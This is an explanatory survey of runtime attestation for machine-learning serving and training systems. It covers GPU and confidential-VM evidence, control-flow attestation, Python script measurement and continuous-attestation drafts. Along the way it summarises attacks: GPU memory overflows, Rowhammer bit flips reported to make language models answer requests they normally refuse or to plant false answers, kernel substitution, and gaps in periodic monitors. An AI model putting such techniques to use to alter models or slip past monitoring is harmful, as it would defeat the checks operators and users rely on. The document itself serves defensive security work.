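# Runtime attestation of machine-learning serving and training systems

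## What does attestation prove about a machine-learning system today?

Remote attestation is a protocol in which a machine, the prover, sends a distant verifier signed evidence about its hardware and software. Companies use it to decide whether to trust a computer they do not control with secrets, such as a customer's medical record or the key to an encrypted model. The usual form, launch-time attestation, covers only what the prover loaded when it started. Runtime attestation would cover what a program does or how it changes while it runs. Researchers have built it for small programs on ordinary processors. Machine learning is harder, partly because much of the code that does the arithmetic is generated only after the machine has started.

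### From a request to an answer

In *Inside vLLM*, Gordic traces a chat request through the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. A Python web server receives the request, splits the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments on which the model works), attaches settings such as the sampling temperature, and passes the request to the least-loaded copy of the engine. The engine runs in a loop. On each turn, a scheduler picks the requests to advance, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampler chooses one according to the settings. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit, and the web server then returns the text.

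Requests from different customers share these turns. The engine joins the requests into one long sequence and uses position indices and masks to keep each request from drawing on the others' tokens. A single answer may take hundreds of turns, with other requests joining and leaving along the way.

The model starts as Python code too, but a GPU does not run Python, so vLLM compiles the code with torch.compile. Govedič, Zou and colleagues explain in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM* that the compiler's front end interprets the Python bytecode and extracts a graph, here a straight sequence of operations on arrays of numbers. When the front end reaches something it cannot handle, such as writing a file, it ends the graph, lets Python do that one thing, and starts a new graph. The back end fuses neighbouring operations, tries different settings for speed, and generates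 GPU kernels, which are functions that the CPU sends to the GPU, where many threads run them at once.

By default, vLLM does this work the first time a server starts and saves the results in a cache directory, which operators can copy between machines with the same environment. vLLM's documentation guarantees that all compilation finishes before the server takes a request. During start-up, the engine also records sequences of kernel launches as CUDA graphs, which it replays later to avoid the overhead of launching each kernel separately.

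*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA system for attesting programs that run across a CPU and a GPU. It also describes how a kernel is translated and run. NVIDIA's tools compile the kernel to an intermediate code called PTX and then to SASS, the native machine code that the GPU executes. The translation to SASS can happen in advance or just in time, at launch. The GPU then runs the kernel in warps, groups of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together unless they take different branches. The GPU runtime never checks that the kernel it dispatches is the intended one.

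A training step goes through the same layers, but after the forward pass, the system also compares the model's predictions with the correct tokens, runs a backward pass to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The compiler traces both passes, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Adjusting the weights complicates attestation. A server can hash its weights once and keep them fixed, but a training job has new weights after every step, and in a large job many machines have to exchange data to produce them.

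### The attestation protocol

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). It distinguishes the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. The same organisation can be both. In one example, a manufacturer ships devices containing an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass the verifier's appraisal.

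The verifier starts the exchange by sending the prover a nonce, a random number used once, so that the prover cannot replay an old answer from when it ran approved software. The prover collects measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code, data or configuration; changing one bit of a file changes its hash. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a machine takes these measurements in layers as it boots. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel before starting that, so no layer supplies its own measurement. The prover then signs the measurements and the nonce with a protected key. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the hardware manufacturer, and compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash of an approved version.

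That last comparison tests for equality, which works because a file either matches the approved file or does not. The behaviour of a running program has no single correct value to compare against, and this causes most of the difficulty with runtime attestation.

Checking the software a rented machine loads at launch is of little use if the machine's owner can alter its memory afterwards. Cloud attestation therefore comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host's operator cannot read or alter in normal operation. With Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, this area holds an entire virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for clusters of such machines, describes how the processor encrypts their memory with keys that the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, never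 holds. The chip's secure processor also hashes the software loaded at launch, before the guest operating system starts. The kernels that torch.compile generates on a first start are created after this hash is taken, so the hash can cover the compiler but not its output. An operator could narrow the gap by including a cache of compiled kernels in the measured image.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the attestation sequence on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud. The client sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a fresh key pair and a certificate, and places the nonce and a hash of the certificate in a 64-byte field of its report. A signing component outside the virtual machine turns the report into a signed quote. The client checks the signature up to Intel's root certificate, then the measurement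 registers, and then the nonce and the certificate hash. Once these checks pass, the client opens an encrypted connection, confirms that the server presents the same certificate, and asks for the GPU's evidence. Without the certificate hash, the client could accept a genuine quote from one machine while connected to another.

One of the registers, MRTD, holds a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. Four others are called runtime measurement registers. To record an event, the hardware extends a register by hashing its old value together with the new measurement, so the final value depends on every event and on their order. Despite their name, these registers hold only the measurements that firmware and software add. CENSUS found some of these four registers still at zero on a machine that had booted normally.

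### What the GPU adds

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine. The two negotiate a shared secret and use keys derived from it to protect data crossing the bus between them. The GPU also blocks the host from accessing its protected memory. NVIDIA publishes little about the mechanism, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100. The researchers scanned the window through which a host reads the GPU's control registers. Turning confidential mode on reduced the share of fields that returned non-zero values from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those fields were for.

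Gu and colleagues also examined the GPU's attestation report. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU. At boot, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs reports. A report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those identifiers to fetch the matching lists of reference values from NVIDIA, then checks each record against them. If all the records match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and begin work. NVIDIA's lists give the records generic numbered names, so an outsider can confirm that a hash is correct but can't tell what was hashed.

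A mismatch can have a harmless cause. GPUs of the H100's generation can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep running, but this repair changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a healthy GPU that has been repaired this way fails attestation.

A match can also cover less than it seems to. NVIDIA's "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that verification succeeded even with a modified operating-system driver. The reply read, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." CENSUS reached the same conclusion and warned that a tampered driver could undermine the encrypted session with the GPU. Evidence about the driver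 has to come from CPU-side measurements of the virtual machine.

The attestation report does not list the GPU kernels that a program later runs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed claims that the current verification can yield. They cover certificates and signatures, the nonce, driver and firmware versions, secure boot, debug status and the result of comparing values from the live GPU with those in the reference list. NVIDIA calls the live values runtime measurements, but none of the claims identifies a kernel or a model. A verifier who asked for a fresh report halfway through a chat would receive hashes of the same kinds of components.

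The CPU's evidence and the GPU's evidence usually go to separate services. Intel describes an architecture with two independent verifiers, its own for the virtual machine and NVIDIA's for the GPU. CENSUS had to join the two kinds of evidence by hand, because Intel's combined method did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025. When joined successfully, the combined evidence shows that an approved image started inside a genuine confidential virtual machine, attached to a genuine GPU with approved firmware. This is a substantial guarantee about the starting point, but it does not cover the prompts, kernels and answers that come later.

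### Attesting a path instead of a file

The same chained hash can record what a program did. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced control-flow attestation, in which the prover records the order in which a program's instructions ran and a verifier checks it against the permitted paths. Suppose a program has three blocks. Block A checks a variable that records whether the user has logged in, then jumps either to B, which runs privileged commands, or to C, which refuses them. An isolated measurement engine computes h = H(0, A), and then H(h, B) or H(h, C), where H is a hash function. It signs the final value together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier has already computed both permitted values from its own copy of the program. If an attacker corrupts the address to which A jumps and sends execution into other code, the signed value matches neither. If the attacker changes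 the login variable instead, the verifier receives the permitted value for the path through B, and can detect the attack if it knows that nobody had logged in. Launch-time attestation would pass in both cases because the program file is unchanged.

Control-flow integrity, an older defence, starts from a similar map of permitted jumps, but it runs on the machine itself and blocks a forbidden jump as it happens, without reporting the path to an outside verifier. In the three-block program, it would stop the corrupted jump but would not detect the flipped variable, because the jump from A to B is permitted. Lindenmeier and colleagues distinguish it from control-flow attestation, which only records and reports, leaving the verifier to decide whether to raise an alarm or halt the system.

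Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi with a syringe pump's control program, which has about 13,000 instructions, and considered only single-threaded programs. Even in this simple setting, loops were a problem because every possible number of repetitions gives another legal hash, so C-FLAT measures each loop separately to limit the number of hashes. They also excluded attacks that change data without changing the program's path. That exclusion matters a great deal for language models, because two sets of weights for the same architecture can send the program down the same path and produce quite different answers. Even a perfect record of control flow would therefore need a separate measurement of the weights. Lindenmeier and colleagues knew of no system before NVIDIA's WarpGuard that attested control flow on the GPU; existing checks stopped once the kernel had loaded.

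### Who is asking

How much attestation helps depends on whom the verifier distrusts. A customer who sends private prompts to a rented machine mostly fears whoever controls the host, such as a cloud engineer with access to the hypervisor or an intruder who has taken it over. Launch-time attestation and memory encryption were designed for this customer, and large services already use them. WhatsApp runs some of its AI features in confidential virtual machines that are meant to hide messages even from Meta, its owner. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's device checks the measurements against a third party's record when it sets up the session. The guarantee still depends on careful engineering. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including eight serious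 ones that could have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections.

An operator that runs its own service worries instead that somebody will exploit a bug in approved software. A TEE is little help, since Asad and colleagues state that a bug in the workload remains exploitable inside one because the hardware protects the environment and not the program's logic. Abera and colleagues devised control-flow attestation for this case. The operator can reasonably trust its own operating system and tracing tool, and the design of NVIDIA's WarpGuard assumes this. It treats the operating system, GPU drivers, GPU runtime and tracer as trusted, and only the application as suspect.

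A regulator, or a customer with a contract to enforce, may suspect the operator itself of serving a cheaper model than it promised or leaving out a safety filter. A matching hash helps them only to the extent that they know what software it represents. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reports that the virtual machine's image was not reproducible, which hinders third-party review because outsiders cannot rebuild the image from its source code and check that the hash matches. CENSUS had a similar problem a layer below the virtual machine, with Intel's TDX module, whose measurement outsiders had to accept as a black box.

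Control-flow attestation alone does not answer the regulator's question either. NVIDIA's WarpGuard depends on trustworthy drivers and tracing software, but a dishonest operator may control both and could make the tracer report a clean run. A regulator could rely on that report only if the tracer were part of the measured image, the operator could not tamper with it, and launch-time attestation showed that it was there.

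## What can go wrong after an approved system has started?

A launch measurement stays the same when an attacker later alters the program in memory or the data it works on, or when the operator changes the system through the approved software's ordinary settings. Only some of these changes would show up in a record of what the program did.

### Five attacks on a CPU-GPU program

Lindenmeier and colleagues sort attacks on programs that span a CPU and a GPU into five classes. Their running example is a robot whose CPU program reads the sensors, picks a vision model to suit the surroundings, sends the model's kernels to the GPU and turns the result into a command for the motors.

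An attacker can hijack control flow on the CPU. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to in memory, often close to the function's own variables. If the function copies more data into a variable than it can hold, the excess can overwrite that address, and the program then returns to an address the attacker chose. In the robot, it might jump past a safety check between the model's output and the motors, even if every instruction it runs comes from the approved file.

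Control flow on the GPU is open to the same kind of attack. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector, a common operation in neural networks. The kernel fills a fixed-size array but never checks the input that sets how many values to write, so too large a number makes it overwrite its return address.

An attacker can also interfere where the CPU hands work to the GPU, without changing the control flow on either processor. The CPU treats a GPU kernel as data, so an attacker who can write to the CPU's memory can alter the kernel before the CPU sends it. Changing one multiplication to an addition would leave the kernel's branches intact but could corrupt every answer.

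An attacker can substitute a kernel without adding new code. A program usually ships with several kernels, for different models or levels of precision, and the attacker makes the CPU send the wrong one. A robot, for example, might then run an approved model meant for another task, which outputs "no obstacle" for most images.

The remaining class concerns launch settings, which set how many blocks of threads the GPU starts in each launch and how many threads each block contains. If each block computes one tile of a matrix product, starting only half the blocks leaves half the product uncomputed, and the next layer reads whatever was already in the memory for the missing half.

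The team staged only the GPU hijack and reasoned about altered kernels, substituted kernels and changed launch settings. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, they overflowed an array in a test kernel, causing the kernel to run a function that adds 10 to a buffer instead of one that adds 1. NVIDIA's WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump.

CPU hijacks are the most familiar of the five outside the laboratory. They usually begin with a memory-safety error, such as writing past the end of an array. *CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure that such errors account for 75% of the flaws that attackers exploited in real systems before a fix existed. It also cites reports of attackers using GPU flaws to get around a system's defences rather than to change a model's output.

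### Why GPU memory errors matter

CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, extends C++ and shares its lack of bounds checks, so a kernel can write past the end of an array. On a CPU, the operating system marks memory that holds data as non-executable, so bytes that an attacker sends in as data cannot run as instructions. NVIDIA's GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out, so the GPU can run the contents of an ordinary data buffer as code. An attacker who hijacks a kernel can therefore inject new code as well as rearrange approved instructions. NVIDIA's WarpGuard leaves this kind of code injection out of scope.

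Miele (2015), in *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, overflowed arrays on a GTX Titan Black card and made threads call a function that should have been out of reach. Miele could not run injected code, and concluded that the GPU kept code and data apart. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that overflows on modern GPUs did allow code injection, as well as attacks that chain together fragments of existing code. Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, also studied these code-reuse attacks and called for protections designed for GPUs.

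The number of such bugs in machine-learning software is less clear. Singh and colleagues translated GPU programs into CPU programs so they could use mature fuzzing tools, which repeatedly run a program on mutated inputs to find failures. They fuzzed 14 benchmark programs for 12 hours each and found 122 distinct problems: 15 crashes in GPU kernels, 40 in the accompanying CPU code, and 67 hangs. The kernel bugs included reads and writes outside an array in a matrix-multiplication program. However, the benchmarks were small and many of the crashes came from malformed input files, so the total is a poor guide to the number of bugs in a serving engine such as vLLM.

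In another experiment, they wrote 100 test cases, each containing a memory error. An unprotected GPU caught eight, all of them faulty attempts to free memory. It missed every case in which a kernel read or wrote outside an array, so an operator can't count on a crash to reveal an overflow.

GPU hijacks may be harder in practice than the demonstrations suggest. These attacks overwrite a return address in a thread's private memory, but Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025) found in *GPUArmor* that none of 28 kernels from real applications used that memory. Their sample covered scientific computing, graphics and 5G decoding, but no neural networks. Overflows in other parts of memory can still corrupt data.

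Checking memory accesses as they happen would catch many of these errors. Ibn Ziad and colleagues simulated hardware support for such checks and measured an average slowdown of 2.3%. *CuSafe* (2026) presents a software checker for existing NVIDIA GPUs. The checker slowed 44 programs, including two LLaMA language models, by an average of 13%.

### Wrong data on a permitted path

Other attacks, like the one that changed the login variable in the three-block program, corrupt only data. Lindenmeier and colleagues excluded such data-only attacks inside the GPU because they knew of no practical example. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) demonstrates a family of them in test programs.

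The attacks exploit decisions that a warp makes by vote. Suppose each of its 32 threads checks one record, and a mask in memory determines which threads count. The kernel accepts the batch if every counted thread's record passes. If only thread 5's record is bad, the batch should fail, but changing that thread's mask bit from 1 to 0 makes it pass. The kernel and its launch settings don't change, and the program follows its normal path for an accepted batch.

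A memory bug can corrupt the mask, but so can a misleading value in a well-formed request, or a value that changes after it is checked and before it is used. Memory safety alone would therefore not prevent the attack. One of Santos-Grueiro's tests imitates a retrieval system that scores candidates and admits those above a threshold. The system wrongly accepted 12 of 16 invalid requests when the kernel used the stored mask, and none when the kernel computed which candidates were valid.

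In the main test suite, corrupted data changed the result in all 102 cases, but Santos-Grueiro wrote the test kernels to exhibit the problem and describes the suite as "not a prevalence estimate". Nobody yet knows how often production kernels make security decisions this way. Most of the work in a language model is plain arithmetic, where the weights are a more obvious target.

### Flipped bits

Rowhammer is a way to change memory without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Opening one row many thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from a nearby row until a bit flips. If that bit is part of a model weight, the flip changes the model.

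*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate this on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to land on a memory cell known to flip. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number with five exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing among its 1,000 labels. Flips in the fractional part of a weight changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

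These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. For one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

Carefully chosen bit flips can do subtler harm than making a model get everything wrong, which a customer would soon notice. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes Rowhammer attacks on an A6000 that made language models answer requests they would normally refuse. *TFL* (2026) proposes a method for planting false answers to selected prompts while leaving other answers correct, typically with fewer than 50 flips. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss these false answers.

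*TFL* assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and uses them to choose which bits to flip. Getting the weights is easy when a developer has published them. Bits chosen on one open model can also be used to attack others. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flipping bits selected on a language model also cuts the accuracy of image-and-text models built on it by at least half, without a new search.

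Bit flips can also give an attacker access to code. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach, and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. They changed a single branch in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library, after it had loaded. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running times stayed within 7% of normal. The attack altered a kernel in GPU memory, so a hash taken when the CPU hands over the kernel would not detect the change.

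Both *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach* required the card's memory error correction to be off. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, since it repairs any single flipped bit within a protected word. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this is not enough. Their method produced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 study, and some of these fell within the same word. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and also gained unauthorised control over its memory.

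All of these are researchers' experiments, but the vulnerable hardware is in commercial use. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers renting out affected cards with error correction off by default.

The GPUs in confidential machines have more protection. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips on an A100, which uses a different type of memory. It also notes that confidential mode assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so another customer cannot hammer the memory next to the victim's. That does not address an attacker who already runs code inside the virtual machine, and *GPUBreach* lists the effect of its attack under confidential computing as unknown.

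### Changes by the operator

An operator can change how the system behaves without exploiting a bug. It can serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. It can also edit the system prompt, the instructions that the server places before each conversation.

Changing a model's weights or prompt changes the launch measurement if the operator included both in the measured image and the image's software refuses replacements. If an approved server instead downloads its weights after launch and reads its prompt from a database, both can change while the launch measurement stays the same. The measurement also stays the same when a Python program imports new code after launch.

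A record of kernel launches would reveal some of these changes. A smaller model has fewer or narrower layers, so it launches fewer kernels or launches them with different settings, and lower-precision arithmetic generally needs different kernels. But the record may stay the same if only the weights change, or if an edited prompt is the same length as the original.

Unlike the attacks on GPU memory, changes of this sort have turned up in deployed services. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models with outputs from Meta's released weights, and found statistical differences at 11 of them. The comparison does not establish the cause, which could be rounding or a software bug as easily as a deliberate substitution.

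In May 2025, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok on X that directed the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. A hash of the server's software would have revealed the change only if the hash also covered the prompt.

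## Can a running Python program be attested?

The edit to Grok's system prompt changed how a program behaved by changing its data. To a Python interpreter, a whole program is data in this sense. CPython, the standard interpreter, translates a script into bytecode, a list of simple instructions such as "load this constant" or "call this function". A loop written in C then reads the instructions one at a time and jumps to the machine code that carries out each of them. Every script runs through this same loop. Compare two short ones:

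```python
action = "block"
print(action)
```

```python
action = "allow"
print(action)
```

If a server reads this output to decide what to do with a harmful answer, the scripts have opposite effects. But they compile to the same instructions in the same order and differ only in one stored word. Control-flow attestation of the interpreter, in the style of C-FLAT, would record essentially the same path for both. It might even record small differences between two runs of the same script, because each time CPython starts, it randomises the hashes it uses to look up strings.

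Such a record would still expose an attacker who hijacked the interpreter's C code through a memory error, but it would reveal very little about the Python program.

### Where the evidence could come from

A tool could record bytecode instead of machine code. This would show which branches the Python program took, but the two scripts would still look identical unless the tool also hashed their constants. The tool would also miss most of the computation in machine learning, because libraries such as PyTorch do their arithmetic in compiled code.

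Another option is to log system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact another computer. Both scripts make the same calls and write the same number of bytes, so distinguishing them would require logging the contents. Logs at this level also lack context. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the design document for Python's auditing features, gives the example of a monitor that reports that something started listening on port 5678 but not what led up to it.

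Hashing the source files distinguishes the two scripts, and a verifier can compare the hashes with approved values in the usual way. A file hash does not show which path the program took or cover code that never existed as a file. However, leaving the source files out of the attestation creates a serious weakness even at launch.

### The right interpreter running the wrong program

*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Python programs running in Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single process in an area called an enclave. The programs ran under SCONE, a framework for running ordinary software in enclaves. SCONE's launch measurement covers the Python interpreter but not the scripts, which are stored in an encrypted file system. Any two Python programs that use the same interpreter therefore have the same measurement.

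The attacker controls the host and wants the victim's secrets, which a separate service releases only to an approved enclave. The attacker starts a copy of the approved interpreter in an enclave and configures it to run a script that requests attestation reports from the processor, each containing whatever data the attacker supplies. The attacker then runs an ordinary program outside the enclave that contacts the service and poses as the victim's application. When the service requests evidence, this program gets a report from the enclave with the program's own encryption key in the data field. The signature is genuine, the measurement is the expected one and the key matches, so the service sends the program the victim's configuration, including the key to the encrypted files.

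A nonce does not stop the attack, because the report is new. Putting a hash of the certificate in the report, as in the Google Cloud procedure that CENSUS described, does not stop it either, because the attacker's script chooses what goes into that field. The script and its helper contain only 33 lines of Python and 76 lines of C. Gregor and colleagues also carried out the attack on Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and on a second SGX framework.

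Their remedy gives each enclave its own measurement. The verifier issues a one-time token, and before launch the host adds a page with the token and the verifier's identity to the enclave. The verifier can calculate the expected measurement, and it accepts each token only once. The enclave takes its configuration only from the verifier named on the page, and if the attacker names a different verifier, the measurement changes. The protection slowed real applications by 1.03% to 13.2%.

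Gregor and colleagues warn that AMD SEV and Intel TDX have a similar weakness. One defence is to package the scripts and libraries with the interpreter, but the researchers consider this cumbersome for SGX, especially with a library as complex as TensorFlow. A confidential virtual machine already starts from a single image, so including the scripts in that image should take less work.

### Recording scripts as they load

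A measured image fixes which scripts are available at launch. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record which files the machine then uses. The kernel hashes a file before running it and adds the hash to a measurement list, which a remote verifier needs. It can also appraise the file locally, comparing the hash with a trusted reference value and denying access if they differ.

Whether IMA checks a Python script depends on how the user starts it. With `./script.py`, Linux treats the script as the program to run, so IMA checks it. With `python script.py`, Linux runs the interpreter, which opens the script like any other text file, so IMA doesn't check it. IMA also misses imported modules and code typed after `python -c`, according to the opening post of *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on the Python developers' forum. A server such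 as vLLM starts from one command and imports the rest of its Python code, so nearly the whole program goes unchecked.

An administrator could have IMA measure every file a program opens. IMA's measurement list would then mix code with data, and a hash would not show whether Python ran a file or only read it.

Since Linux 6.14, an interpreter can make the execveat system call with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag before running a file. Linux performs the checks it would make before executing the file and returns the result, but leaves the interpreter to run the code. Zohar (2024), in *[PATCH v23 8/8] ima* connected this call to IMA to let IMA measure and appraise a script regardless of how the user started it.

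Two Linux settings, called securebits, govern how the interpreter should respond. If SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE is on, the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. If SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE is on, it should refuse commands that a user types in or passes as a snippet. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, turning on both makes sense for system services that run only trusted scripts, a description that fits a model server. Both are off by default, in which case the interpreter should still make the call but ignore the answer. This is useful for attestation because IMA can record a script even if the operator blocks nothing.

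Salaün (2024), in *[PATCH v23 0/8] Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, lists the Python commands that should be treated like `./script.py`, including `python script.py` and `python < script.py`. A secure system should be able to forbid `cat script.py | python`, because the interpreter then receives a text stream with no reliable sign of its origin.

All of this depends on the interpreter making the call, which standard CPython did not do when the question came up on the forum. The poster offered to look into adding it. A respondent said that such checks were not "on the table currently", partly because users would expect complete protection and the project did not have the staff to promise it. The respondent recommended building a custom interpreter with Python's audit hooks and offered to add any missing hooks. The poster had found no progress in other interpreters except an open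 request for Perl.

An operator who controls the whole image can realistically use a custom interpreter. Salaün links to a proof of concept for Python and notes that CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux, has used the original form of the mechanism for more than a decade, with patches for Python, Perl, Bash and Java. Like a tracer, the patched interpreter would have to be part of the measured image.

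Turning on enforcement may also break programs that work today. In a review of Zohar's patch, Berger (2024) pointed out that the check requires a file to have execute permission, but `python foo.py` runs a file without it.

Linux normally locks a compiled program against changes while it runs, but it does not lock a script that an interpreter is reading. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed a way for interpreters to request such a lock. Christian Brauner, another Linux developer, rejected it, arguing that it could make arbitrary files unwritable and that applications should solve the problem themselves.

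In the same discussion, Roberto Sassu explained that an attacker could open a file for writing, wait for IMA to hash the genuine contents, and then change them. IMA usually logs a violation when a write overlaps with a measurement, but it skipped this test for executed files because it relied on the lock. Remote attestation would therefore succeed even though the code that ran differed from what IMA had measured. Sassu suggested adding the missing test. Aleksa Sarai pointed to Linux features that make the files read-only, which would also prevent the attack. A model server that runs from a read-only image would already have this protection.

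### Code that never was a file

Python programs can also run code that has no source file. `eval` and `exec` run a string as code, and that string may have arrived over the network while the program was running. A program can also replace a function in a module after loading the module, so the approved file no longer matches the code that runs.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, also mixes data with code. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code chosen by whoever made it, and many developers distribute model weights in formats that rely on pickle. IMA can hash the file when Python opens it, but Linux treats it as an ordinary data file.

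Audit hooks can cover much of this. An operator who builds a custom interpreter can register a C hook before Python starts. CPython then calls the hook at certain sensitive operations, passing it the event's name and some details. The hook receives any source code the program compiles and the name of each class or function looked up during unpickling. Other events cover imports, calls to `exec` and the loading of native libraries through ctypes, Python's interface to compiled code. The hook can log the event, raise an error or end the process, and the Python program cannot remove it.

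A separate hook intercepts the opening of code files, so an operator can check each one before Python loads it. Dower notes that tracing all executed source code requires both kinds of hook, because strings passed to `eval` and `exec` bypass the file hook.

With these tools, an operator could hash each piece of code before it runs and extend a hardware register with the result. A verifier would get an ordered list of the code loaded into the program, and this list would differ for the two scripts above. The list would not show which functions ran or in what order, because ordinary function calls raise no event.

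Checking the list would be harder than collecting it, because legitimate programs also generate code. For instance, Python's dataclasses module writes methods as text and runs them with `exec`, and the front end of torch.compile produces new bytecode. The verifier would need an approved value for each generated piece, or a rule for recognising acceptable ones.

Linux can check a native extension's compiled library file when a program loads it, but Python's audit hooks cannot follow what the library does afterwards. The library can write directly into the interpreter's memory and change a Python object without raising an audit event. Dower (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec* described the general limit: "Once arbitrary code is running, all bets are off." The aim is therefore to check all code before it first runs. Dower and Heimes (2019), in their talk *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency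 for Python*, called audit hooks "one piece of a complete security solution".

The slowdown from hooks used this way is not known. With no hooks attached, adding the events to CPython made most benchmarks between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower, in effect no change. A hook that hashed every string of code would slow the server more, mainly while it was starting and importing its modules. Python's release notes for version 3.15, published in October 2026, include lazy imports among the main changes. A lazy import loads a module only when the program first uses it, so some of the hashing may now happen later, and a new entry could appear in the list long after the server had begun answering requests.

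CPython's JIT compiler records the code a program runs often and translates it into machine code during the run, so no file contains that machine code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* acknowledges that IPE, a Linux feature that blocks unapproved code, cannot verify such code because there is no file to check it against. Operators lose little by leaving the JIT off. Real Python reports that it is still experimental in version 3.15 and makes programs about 7–8% faster on Linux machines with x86-64 processors. A model server would probably gain less, since it spends much of its time in compiled libraries and on the GPU.

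### Watching the program from outside

If a record of the code is incomplete, a monitor can at least look for suspicious behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, published a draft standard in May 2026 that combines the two approaches. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, the image layer covers the installed software, and the runtime layer collects fresh evidence while the program runs, every 60 seconds by default.

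Part of the runtime layer checks the operating-system kernel by hashing the system-call table, which attackers sometimes alter to hide their activity, and comparing the loaded modules with an approved list. The rest monitors applications by collecting new IMA entries, recording each new process and outgoing network connection, and comparing the pattern of system calls with a learned baseline.

A component inside or next to the TEE checks this evidence and publishes only a signed verdict, because the evidence itself can run to gigabytes and may be private. If a check fails, the machine immediately loses its trusted status, and the organisation relying on it can then cut off its access to encryption keys. The same happens if the machine sends no report for twice the usual interval, a limit of two minutes by default.

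A busy server answers many requests in the minute between collections. Logged events such as a new process remain in the log until the next collection, but if an attacker changed a table in memory and restored it within that minute, the next hash would not reveal the change.

The draft calls for hashing the system prompt and safety-filter settings when the server loads them, which would reveal some of the operator's changes described earlier. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them at boot would delay startup. Spina and colleagues instead use authenticated encryption, which detects tampering as the server decrypts the weights.

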